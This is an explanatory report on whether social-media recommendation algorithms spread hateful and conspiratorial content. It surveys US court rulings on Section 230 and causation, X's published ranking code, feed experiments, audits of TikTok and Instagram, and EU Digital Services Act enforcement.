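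### Section 230 and the Supreme Court

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, American courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. Platforms can therefore get most lawsuits over their users' posts dismissed, but they can still be sued over what they say themselves.

Families who sue over recommendations have to get past this immunity and then show that the platform caused the harm. Courts decided each of the cases below before trial, by assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true and asking whether they would be enough for the case to proceed.

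| Case | Harm | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter v. Taamneh | Istanbul nightclub attack, 2017 | US Supreme Court, May 2023 | Claim failed because the companies had not knowingly given substantial help |
| Gonzalez v. Google | Paris attacks, 2015 | US Supreme Court, May 2023 | Sent back without a ruling on Section 230 |
| Anderson v. TikTok | Death of a ten-year-old girl, 2021 | Third Circuit, August 2024 | Revived because Section 230 did not cover TikTok's own recommendations |
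| M.P. v. Meta | Charleston church shooting, 2015 | Fourth Circuit, February 2025 | Dismissed under Section 230 and for lack of causation |
| Doe v. Meta | Violence against the Rohingya | Ninth Circuit, April 2026 | Dismissed under Section 230 |
| Patterson v. Meta | Buffalo shooting, 2022 | New York Court of Appeals, November 2026 | Dismissed, for the largest platforms because the shooting was not a foreseeable result of their design |

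In *Taamneh*, a victim's relatives accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding the terrorist group Islamic State by hosting and recommending its material. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous court that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and matched any material with whoever was likely to view it. Matching without regard to content is why a recommendation system can lead a yoga group's members to an anti-vaccine group, but it helped the companies in court. The law punishes people who knowingly assist terrorism, and a system that recommends Islamic State videos in the same way as cookery videos is poor evidence of intent.

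The family in *Gonzalez* asked the court whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The justices declined to answer because, after *Taamneh*, the complaint had little chance of succeeding anyway.

### Whether a feed is the platform's own speech

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a free-speech case, then complicated the question of immunity. It concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it shapes a feed according to its own content standards. She did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online.

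A downstream filter against extremist groups applies a content standard, so it falls within the protection Kagan described. A ranking model that learns only from which users joined which groups is much closer to the kind of feed whose protection she left undecided. Most real feeds combine such a filter with such a model.

Two months later, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on *Moody* in ruling against TikTok. The platform had shown a ten-year-old, Nylah Anderson, a video of a choking "challenge", and she died attempting it. The judges reasoned that if a feed is TikTok's own expression, its recommendations are TikTok's speech, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. They added that they might have ruled differently if Anderson had found the video through a search. The ruling allowed her mother's claim to continue but did not decide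 whether the recommendation caused the death.

A New York appeals court drew nearly the opposite conclusion from *Moody* in July 2025, when it dismissed the Buffalo families' claims by three votes to two. Goldman reports in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that the majority held that Section 230 and the First Amendment both protected the platforms. The majority saw choosing which posts to show as a publisher's ordinary work, whether an editor or an algorithm does it.

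The Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a position between these rulings. In its brief in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), it argues that removing Section 230 immunity from all recommendation algorithms would have devastating consequences for free speech online. The Institute would keep the immunity unless a platform contributes to the alleged illegality beyond amplifying speech. Under this test, most of the conduct described in this report would remain immune because it consists of amplification.

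TikTok abandoned its appeal to the Supreme Court, as Goldman notes in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, so the *Anderson* case did not produce a nationwide ruling.

### Charleston and the Rohingya lawsuit

In 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. One of them was the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, whose daughter hid under a desk with her mother during the attack. The daughter later sued Meta, alleging that Facebook had used Roof's online history to connect him with communities that made his views more extreme.

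The Fourth Circuit ruled two to one for Meta on Section 230. According to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*, the panel also said that the allegations, even if true, would not show that Facebook caused the shooting. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). In his manifesto, Roof gave a different account, writing that he found a white supremacist organisation's website by searching Google for a phrase about Black people's crimes against white people. He wrote the manifesto for an audience, so his account may not be reliable.

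In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), two Rohingya women sought at least $150 billion on behalf of people driven from their homes. They alleged that Facebook's ranking promoted hateful posts because users reacted to them, and that likes and comments then encouraged people to write more. Their claim was that the system promoted any post that drew a response, not that Meta preferred hateful content. Judge Ryan Nelson illustrated this with a fish curry recipe that attracts less engagement than a false post about Rohingya conspiracies.

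The judges held that matching users with content counts as publishing under the court's precedents, even when users have not asked for it. All three then said, in opinions they signed, that the court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly in those precedents. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, urged a larger panel to reconsider the immunity for recommendations. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

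### The Buffalo ruling on causation

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, voted four to three on 23 November 2026 to uphold the dismissal of the Buffalo lawsuits. For Discord, Twitch, its owner Amazon and 4chan, the majority relied on Section 230, because the complaints had not specified what made those services addictive. For Meta, Google and Reddit, it ruled on causation instead. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain".

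The ruling concerns proximate cause, the legal requirement that a harm be a natural and foreseeable result of what the defendant did. Whether the harm would have happened otherwise is a separate, factual question. Under this ruling, the families' claims would fail even if they could prove that Gendron would never have attacked anyone without the platforms' recommendations. The court therefore did not rule out that the recommendations influenced him.

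Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the platforms were addictive by design. She voted against the families because Gendron had planned the murders at length, and because the platforms' addictive features had allegedly harmed him rather than the victims directly. She knew of no other case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. The three dissenters would have let the families' lawsuits continue. They pointed to Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict", according to WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

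The families' case is difficult partly because, to avoid Section 230 immunity, they have to blame the product's design and not the posts it displays. But design alone doesn't explain a racist massacre, since an equally addictive feed without extremist posts would not have taught Gendron the Great Replacement theory. Halligan made a similar point when she noted that the plaintiffs treated extremist content as necessary to the chain of causation.

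Lawsuits over addiction avoid this problem because the user is also the victim. In Los Angeles, a woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms. The New York majority expressly limited its ruling to the unusual facts of the Buffalo case, so the ruling doesn't prevent addicted users from suing there.

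A further change in procedure could make more evidence available. In August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel held that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to grant it immunity. If a radicalisation case survives a first challenge in that circuit, the plaintiffs can therefore seek the platform's records of what it recommended to the attacker and whether he clicked. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that the ruling will expose services of every size to long and costly lawsuits.

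## X's published ranking code and experiments on its feed

Most lawsuits over recommendations have ended before the plaintiffs could see a platform's records. X (called Twitter until 2023) has voluntarily published part of its ranking code, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes that no other major social network has done so. The code shows how X's filters treat a labelled post, but not how X decides which posts to label. Experiments provide better evidence of what the feed promotes, although most measured politics rather than hatred or conspiracy theories.

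### The 2023 and 2026 releases

Twitter published code for its "For You" feed in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk said the test of its openness was whether outsiders could predict fairly well which posts people would see, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026), a blogger's notes on the code.

In January 2026 X released a rewritten system in a new repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised an update every four weeks. The next one didn't come until May, and a much larger release followed in August.

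| | 2023 release | 2026 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | Real Graph, which predicts how likely a user is to interact with an author | Thunder, a store of recent posts |
| Posts from other accounts | GraphJet, which explores what followed and similar users have interacted with, and SimClusters, which sorts users and posts into 145,000 communities | Phoenix, which searches for posts whose embeddings suit the user's |
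| Ranking model | Neural network with 48 million parameters | Larger model adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI |
| Weights in the ranking formula | Public | Secret in January, public from August |
| Trained ranking model | Secret | Small demonstration version from May |
| Safety classifiers | Training code for four models | Some code from May, without the prompts |

Both versions of the ranking code follow the same general pipeline as most large platforms. In 2023, Twitter's software cut about 500 million daily posts to 1,500 candidates before ranking them. The 2023 column draws on BestHub's *Overview of Twitter's Open‑Source Recommendation Algorithm Architecture* and ByteByteGo's *How does Twitter recommend “For You” Timeline in 1.5 seconds?*.

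In the 2023 code, a post by a paying subscriber could get up to four times the score among the author's followers and twice among other people, according to posts collected in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. The code also contained labels for Democrats, Republicans and Musk himself, reportedly for monitoring. Twitter soon deleted the part that measured how often it showed posts from such groups. Those measurements would have been more useful to outsiders than most of the code, because they could have shown whether the feed favoured one party.

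The new system has fewer rules of this kind. In its description of the May release, X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The ranking model instead learns from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. If the model has learned to favour one kind of account, that preference will be in its numerical weights, and nobody can find it by reading the code.

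X has released only a two-layer miniature of that model. The version in use is larger, though X hasn't disclosed its size, and it takes as input users' histories that outsiders don't have. So although outsiders can run the miniature, they can't carry out the test that Musk proposed in 2023.

### What the ranking model predicts

X's description lists 15 actions that the ranking model predicts for each post. Eleven raise the post's score, including liking, replying, sharing, following the author and lingering on the post. The four that lower it are tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. X adds up the weighted predictions, as other platforms do, then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

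According to *x-algo*, an outside analysis of the May code, the ranking model uses numerical identifiers and past engagement and does not use the text of posts. It can therefore link anti-vaccine accounts solely because they share an audience.

The negative weights are large. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's thread from about the start of December 2026, gives +0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Suppose a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a "not interested". Ignoring all other actions, its score is

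0.10 × 0.708 − 0.001 × 55.72 = 0.0708 − 0.0557 = 0.0151

The "not interested" weight was −43.2 in August, and X has since changed it four times. The same post would have scored 0.0276 with the August weight, so the changes cut its score by nearly half.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula, because it lets people teach the feed what they don't want. The weight offers less protection to someone receptive to extremist posts. If the chance that such a person marks the post in the example "not interested" falls to 0.01%, the post scores 0.0652, more than four times its original score. The formula therefore ranks the post higher for people who are less likely to reject it.

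### Filters that read labels

Before scoring, X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from authors or with keywords that the user has blocked or muted. None of these filters checks whether a post is hateful or false. After the system chooses the highest-scoring posts, a visibility filter removes those that X classes as spam, violence, gore and similar material. Other platforms also use downstream filters of this kind.

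The visibility filter looks up labels that other software has attached to a post and applies the rule for each label. Twitter described the 2023 version as a "centralized rule engine" that could hide a post, put a notice on it or lower its rank. Twitter removed part of that code before publishing it.

In the same release, Twitter published training code for four models that could produce such labels. Two detected sexual images and text. A third detected toxic posts, meaning insults and some harassment that the rules allowed, and a fourth detected abuse that broke the rules, including hate speech. Twitter withheld its other models and rules because people might use them to evade detection. It also withheld its training data and trained models, so outsiders could not check which posts the four models would flag.

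X added a system called Grox in May 2026 to detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce policies. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* describes the part that detects coordinated spam in replies. A language model reads a thread and flags suspicious replies, then fixed rules confirm or reject each flag. If a flag is confirmed, the reply gets a ranking score of zero and a label for the visibility filter.

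X left out the prompts that tell the language model what to look for. According to a comment in the code, this was to make the system harder to game. X has also withheld the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules. These systems are more relevant to hateful posts than the spam detector is. The anonymous guide *What's missing* adds that X replaced several severity thresholds with the placeholder 9.99.

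These omissions matter because the prompt and the threshold determine what a filter catches. Suppose X's public code removes every post with a certain label, and a new conspiracy theory starts to spread. A reader can confirm that the filter would remove a labelled post, but can't tell whether the classifier would label posts promoting the theory. X could also retune the classifier without changing the filter's code.

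The released code reveals some policy choices. The spam detector ignores replies to posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and it doesn't label replies from accounts with high reputation scores or the grey badge that marks governments and officials. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* found that in one part of the code X saves a score of zero whether or not it applies the label. X can therefore demote an exempt account's reply without labelling it.

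That gap weakens Under the Hood, a tool X introduced in August to show some users the labels on their accounts and posts. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report, people who have posted at least ten times in a month can download a summary. The tool could help someone who suspects that X is secretly demoting them, but it can't show whether X misses most hateful posts, because a missed post has no label.

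Labels can also change a post's score instead of removing the post. Mick reports that X began looking up labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and that the ranking formula is meant to ignore predicted replies when a post is labelled as fishing for them. This is more precise than demotion by a fixed percentage, since it removes only the reward the poster was seeking. The public code omits one switch, so Mick could not confirm that the change was in force.

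### Political amplification on the old Twitter

The best evidence on how the old Twitter treated political parties came from researchers inside the company. Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared the reach of politicians' posts among users of the algorithmic feed with their reach among a control group of nearly two million accounts that had a chronological feed.

The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than centrist ones, which is evidence against the idea that it favoured politicians in proportion to how extreme they were. The control group still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and retweeted, so the comparison probably understates amplification.

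The study grouped posts by who wrote them, regardless of content. A far-right politician's post about train fares counted towards the far right's total, while an anonymous account's racist post didn't count. The study's result for extreme parties is therefore weak evidence about hateful posts, most of which come from people who hold no office. The mainstream right's advantage also doesn't show that Twitter intended to help it, since posts from the right may have drawn more engagement.

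### Turning the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether such amplification changes opinions, run without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

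At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and of turning it off among the other 3,759.

| Effect of the switch | Turning it on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reduce their use of X | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
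| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

In this table, all the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. The shift on the Trump investigations, from 19.6% to 25.2%, is equivalent to about one person in 18 changing their answer. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. The change came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or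 how much they disliked the other side.

Turning the algorithm off changed the index by an estimated +0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. Reversing the effect of turning it on would have changed the index by −0.12, so the failure to find an effect was not due to a small sample.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain much of this asymmetry. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts on each feed for some participants. Conservative posts were about 20% more common on the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, and posts from political activists 27% more common.

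The algorithm promoted activists on both the left and the right, but people who turned it on became more likely to follow only the conservative ones. Users keep the accounts they follow when they turn the algorithm off, so these follows also changed their chronological feeds. After the seven weeks, those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

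This is direct evidence that subscriptions and follows can hide the influence of earlier recommendations, which the studies of YouTube viewers could only raise as a possibility. An experiment that turns recommendations off can therefore find no effect even if the recommendations had already changed people's views. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this as a reason why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on political attitudes from switching users to a chronological feed.

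Differences between the two groups of users could also explain the asymmetry. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. Assigning new users to a feed at random, before they had followed anyone, would avoid this problem.

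The experiment measured political amplification and its effect on opinions. The researchers sorted posts by their political leaning and the type of account, not by whether they were hateful or conspiratorial. The "activist" category could include both ordinary campaigners and extremists, so the new follows don't show that people moved towards extremist communities. X's algorithm has also changed a great deal since 2023.

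### Abusive posts and election rumours

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bandy and Lazovich (2023) randomly assigned Twitter users to an algorithmic or chronological feed. Abusive posts made up a smaller share of the algorithmic feed, but its users saw more abusive posts in total.

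Both results can be true because the algorithm keeps people on the site longer. If someone reads 100 posts on a chronological feed and 3% are abusive, they see three abusive posts. If the algorithm lowers the share to 2% but the person reads 200 posts, they see four. The share is the better measure of what the algorithm selects, but a person's exposure to abuse depends on the total.

More recent evidence suggests the share may also have become higher on the algorithmic feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to run 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 American election. Each model played one of 14 invented people and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarising and right-leaning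 posts than their chronological feed did. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts. In an experiment with real users, Milli and colleagues (2025) also found that the algorithm amplified emotional posts that attacked the other political side.

The two studies are too different to show that Musk caused the change in toxic posts. Bandy and Lazovich observed real people, while Morosini and colleagues used new accounts controlled by a language model, during an unusually heated month. Toxicity is also an imprecise measure of hatred. Twitter's own classifiers separated insults that its rules allowed from hate speech that broke them, so a more toxic feed may contain more rudeness but no more racism.

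Duskin and colleagues came closest to measuring conspiratorial content, because they counted posts about false or misleading election rumours. Before the 2022 midterms they created 20 automated accounts, each starting by following one Senate candidate. Twice a day, half of the accounts followed six more people whom their existing contacts had retweeted, and the other half followed six from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. The accounts never liked or posted anything. Twitter restricted two, leaving 18 to analyse.

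The politics of the accounts followed had the largest effect on what appeared in a feed. The algorithm shifted every group's feed slightly to the right. It also increased exposure to election rumours for right-leaning accounts and those with mixed networks, but not for left-leaning ones. So the same algorithm can spread a false story among people whose contacts already favour it and have little effect elsewhere.

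Accounts saw fewer links to unreliable websites on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, but those links made up a larger share of the news links shown to left-leaning and mixed accounts. This can happen if the algorithm shows fewer news links overall. For example, if 100 chronological posts include 20 news links, two of them unreliable, the unreliable share is 10%. If 100 algorithmic posts include eight news links, one of them unreliable, the share is 12.5%.

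The study used only 18 accounts, five of them right-leaning, so its findings are a rough guide to what real users saw. The accounts were also passive, which excluded the feedback loop in which a user likes one rumour and is shown more. A person who engaged with rumours might well have seen a larger increase.

Recommendations did not always make exposure worse. In an earlier analysis of the same period, Duskin and colleagues found that networks built from "Who to Follow" suggestions were less politically uniform, and less likely to share false election stories, than networks built from the retweets of people the accounts already followed.

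### Support for violence

None of these studies measured whether people came to support violence, but a 2021 experiment by Wolfowicz and colleagues did. New Twitter users either accepted or suppressed the platform's suggestions, and the outcome was whether they justified suicide bombing. The experiment therefore measured radicalisation, not how much extremist material the algorithm showed.

One strength of the experiment was that it started with people who had never used Twitter. Experiments on existing users are complicated by the platform's earlier recommendations, which may have shaped whom those users follow. But the researchers found no direct effect of the suggestions, only one that depended on how closed each person's network had become. Those networks formed after the experiment began, and the suggestions may have changed them. People with closed networks in the two groups may therefore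 have differed in other ways, which makes this result less reliable than a simple comparison of the groups.

The sample was also very small, with 96 participants. If they were split evenly, the experiment was likely to detect only effects larger than about 0.57 standard deviations, nearly five times the overall shift in opinion of 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues measured. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.12 with the same simple comparison would take about 2,200 people.

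## Recent tests of TikTok and Instagram, and the regulators' response

TikTok's "For You" feed plays one short video after another, and Instagram does much the same with Reels, its short videos. A YouTube viewer picks from a list of suggestions, but someone using a short-video feed mostly decides when to swipe to the next video.

The time spent on each video is therefore a major signal of what the user likes. Someone who swipes through 200 videos in an hour gives the system 200 measurements of their interest, compared with about six from an hour of ten-minute videos on YouTube. The system can also learn what users like when they follow few accounts. Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that TikTok led the industry away from feeds centred on people's real-world connections.

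This design almost closes the gap between what a system recommends and what people watch, because a recommended video starts playing before the user has chosen anything. Viewing time also can't distinguish interest from shock. Suppose 2% of a new user's feed is hateful, and after every 30 videos the system resets the hateful share to match the share of time the user spent on hateful videos. If the user stays twice as long on these as on other videos, the odds of seeing one double in each round:

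2% → 3.9% → 7.5% → 14% → 25% → 40% → 57%

After six rounds, or 180 videos, more than half of the feed is hateful. For a user who swipes hateful videos away in half the usual time, the share falls to 0.03%. Real systems are more complicated, but the example shows why a test's result depends heavily on how the tester responds to hateful videos.

### Sixty-eight accounts on TikTok

The most careful recent test is *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia, ran 68 scripted accounts through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026. They covered four contested topics (flat earth, vaccination, climate change and US politics) and used cooking as a neutral comparison.

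Each account searched TikTok for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that took its assigned side. A day later it began using the For You feed for up to an hour a day. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1, to identify each video's topic and side from its description and transcript. The account watched matching videos in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two. On 350 videos the researchers had labelled by hand, the model got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90%.

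The first 32 accounts started with both cooking videos and a contested topic. Another 32 started with only a contested topic, but also watched and liked any cooking videos TikTok later recommended. Both groups ran for 15 days. The last four accounts watched both sides of US politics for nine days.

Pecher and colleagues measured gradual changes (drift) in the share of a feed's videos that matched the account's interests, the balance between the contested topic and cooking, and the balance between the two sides of the topic.

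In the first group, the share of matching videos quickly rose to about 70%, but nearly all of them were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the contested topic after the third day made little difference. The second group's results varied greatly by topic.

| Topic | Videos on the topic (eight accounts, 15 days) | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
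| Vaccination | 126 | 1 |
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |

Political videos stayed common throughout, and cooking videos made up about a quarter of the feed. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days. Popularity doesn't fully explain the differences, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had been used a similar number of times.

TikTok may be filtering out vaccination and climate change as whole topics. The researchers found that it often blocked searches about climate change with a notice saying the topic was unavailable. Such a filter would have the same drawback as Facebook's block on political groups. Half of the climate accounts were used to look for videos that accepted the science, and they too received almost none.

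The accounts watched every cooking video to the end and liked it, which also contributed to these results because the feedback loop favoured cooking. Someone who skipped recipes might have kept receiving flat-earth videos for longer. No account started with cooking alone, so the audit can't show how many conspiracy videos reach people who have never looked for any.

The balance between the two sides matters most for conspiracy theories. Pro-flat-earth accounts received mostly videos supporting the theory (p = 9.2 × 10⁻¹¹). Accounts on the debunking side received an average of only eight videos on the subject in 15 days. If that average is per account, the four pro-flat-earth accounts received about 700 of the 735 flat-earth videos, or 12 a day each. Anti-vaccine accounts received an average of two videos about vaccines.

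On US politics, accounts that had watched one side mostly continued to receive that side, with no drift over time. For the four accounts that liked both sides, the share of political videos opposing the right rose from about 85% to about 90% (−0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means that all of them oppose the right). Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain this. They also cite an audit from the 2024 election that instead found a skew towards Republican content. Some of the same researchers had reported in 2025 that TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date.

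The tiny p-values make the findings look more certain than they are, because the audit observed a few accounts repeatedly. It recorded which side a video took but not how extreme it was, so it could not have detected a move from mild conspiracy theories to violent ones.

### Antisemitic posts on Instagram

Several tests in 2026 looked specifically for hateful material. *Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026) describes one by the Combat Antisemitism Movement (CAM), an advocacy group. The Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* describes another, which inspired Harrison Dupré (2026), a reporter at the news site Futurism, to try the same thing for *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*. P3 Nyheter, a Swedish Radio news programme, tested both Instagram and TikTok, and its reporters discussed the results on a podcast about investigative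 journalism, Scoop's *Veckans gräv 40* (2026).

| Test | What the accounts did before hateful posts filled or entered the feed | Control account | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Followed mainstream wellness or fitness creators and engaged only with mainstream posts | None mentioned | None by publication |
| Nexus Project | Searched for "synagogue" and watched suggested videos, including antisemitic ones | None mentioned | Meta alleged inaccuracies and said hateful conduct had not become more common |
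| Futurism | Searched for neutral terms about Judaism, then opened hateful posts and accounts | None mentioned | Meta said this was not how genuine users behave |
| Swedish Radio | Scrolled without searching for political content | None mentioned | TikTok said the sample was too small |

CAM's test is the closest to the example of a yoga group whose members are recommended an anti-vaccine group. Its researchers used one wellness account and one fitness account for 45 minutes a day over three days. They classified 32% of the 59 videos recorded from the wellness account as coded or explicit antisemitism, and 24% of the 71 from the fitness account. On the third day, each account received about nine explicitly antisemitic videos, a category that included translated speeches by Hitler.

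These percentages probably overstate how much of the feed was antisemitic, because they cover only videos that CAM considered "classifiable". The wellness account's third session produced about 29 of these in 45 minutes, or one every 93 seconds, and people usually get through Reels much faster than that. If the account saw 180 videos in that session, the nine explicit ones were 5% of the feed, not the 31% that CAM reports. The coded category is also broad. It includes claims that 9/11 was an inside job or that Covid was a hoax, which need not refer to Jews.

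The researchers didn't like, share or comment on the hateful videos, but they recorded a link to each one. If they paused on a video to do so, Instagram may have treated the extra time as interest. Both accounts ended up being shown similar antisemitic material, which CAM argues is a sign of a deep failure in the algorithm. Collaborative filtering could produce the same result if the audiences for wellness and fitness both overlap with the audience for conspiracy accounts.

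Stub reports in *Instagram pushes mainstream wellness users toward antisemitic content, watchdog says* that the Combat Antisemitism Movement (CAM) chose the two subjects because they were close to conspiratorial ideas, and that it called the study exploratory. A third account that followed gardeners would have helped to show whether the subject mattered. An earlier CAM project, *Engineered Exposure* (2026), is even harder to interpret. It documents 100 inflammatory posts that Instagram recommended over four days in March, but a collection of offensive posts can't show how common they are.

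The Nexus Project's test account followed only Instagram's official account. Its first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated video, with more than a million views, of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist. The tester had shown no interest in hateful material at that point, so the result is good evidence of a problem with Instagram's search. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, found a similar video among the first results on another account. When she typed "Jews", Instagram suggested a search for the claim that Jews control everything.

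The tests are weaker evidence about the feed. The Nexus Project's feed became almost entirely antisemitic after less than an hour of watching antisemitic Reels. Harrison Dupré opens her second article by attributing her feed to a few neutral searches, but later explains that she also tapped on hateful posts and scrolled through the accounts that shared them. Conspiracy theories about Jews reached her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Both tests show how fast Instagram responds to apparent interest in hateful posts, but not what a typical user sees.

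Harrison Dupré found that tapping on shocking results also affected later searches. When she repeated her original searches, Instagram returned almost nothing but bigoted and conspiratorial posts. Meta told Futurism that creating an account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". That is too dismissive, because a student looking up Judaism for an essay could easily tap on a shocking result out of curiosity.

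In reply to the Nexus Project, Meta said it had kept all its rules specific to antisemitism and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025. Prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules, so it can miss hateful posts that Meta has allowed since it loosened those rules in January 2025. It is also an average across all users, so it could stay steady while a small number of feeds fill with hateful posts.

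### Eight Swedish profiles

Swedish Radio's test was closer to ordinary use. Reporters created eight fake profiles based on typical young voters and scrolled for several hours a day for months, from three places in Sweden. They collected more than 10,000 posts and analysed them with an AI tool they had built. Nazi content and posts glorifying violence appeared on TikTok within minutes, although the profiles had not searched for anything political. The male profiles received much more political content than the female ones.

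When TikTok objected to the size of the sample, one of the reporters, Matilda Skarehag, pointed to the 10,000 posts. For many questions, though, the sample size is the number of profiles, which was eight, because posts shown to the same profile are not independent. Eight profiles are not enough to establish how many young Swedes see Nazi content.

They can still reveal a large difference between groups. If there were four male and four female profiles, and every male profile received more political content than every female one, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 70. But the profiles represented different kinds of voter, so the reporters may also have lingered on different content for the male and female profiles. Giving a male and a female profile identical viewing habits would test whether gender alone makes a difference.

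### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess how their design, including their recommendation systems, contributes to "systemic risks". These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and people's well-being. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce these risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. These duties can therefore cover lawful posts if recommending them creates such a risk.

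Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. It doesn't use a person's history, so it can't link a wellness fan to a conspiracy community, but popular videos can be hateful too. Lempkowicz (2026), in *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral*, reports on a CAM study of 1,960 videos from Instagram accounts that post short clips. The 92 antisemitic videos were nearly seven times as likely as the others to be among an account's most viewed. Instagram's recommendations may have produced some of those views.

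The larger weakness of Article 38 is that users have to choose the unprofiled feed, and most people keep the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands, and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed.

### The case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess or reduce the risk of rabbit holes. The term here means repeated exposure to similar videos, which need not become more extreme. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples and does not mention hatred or conspiracy theories.

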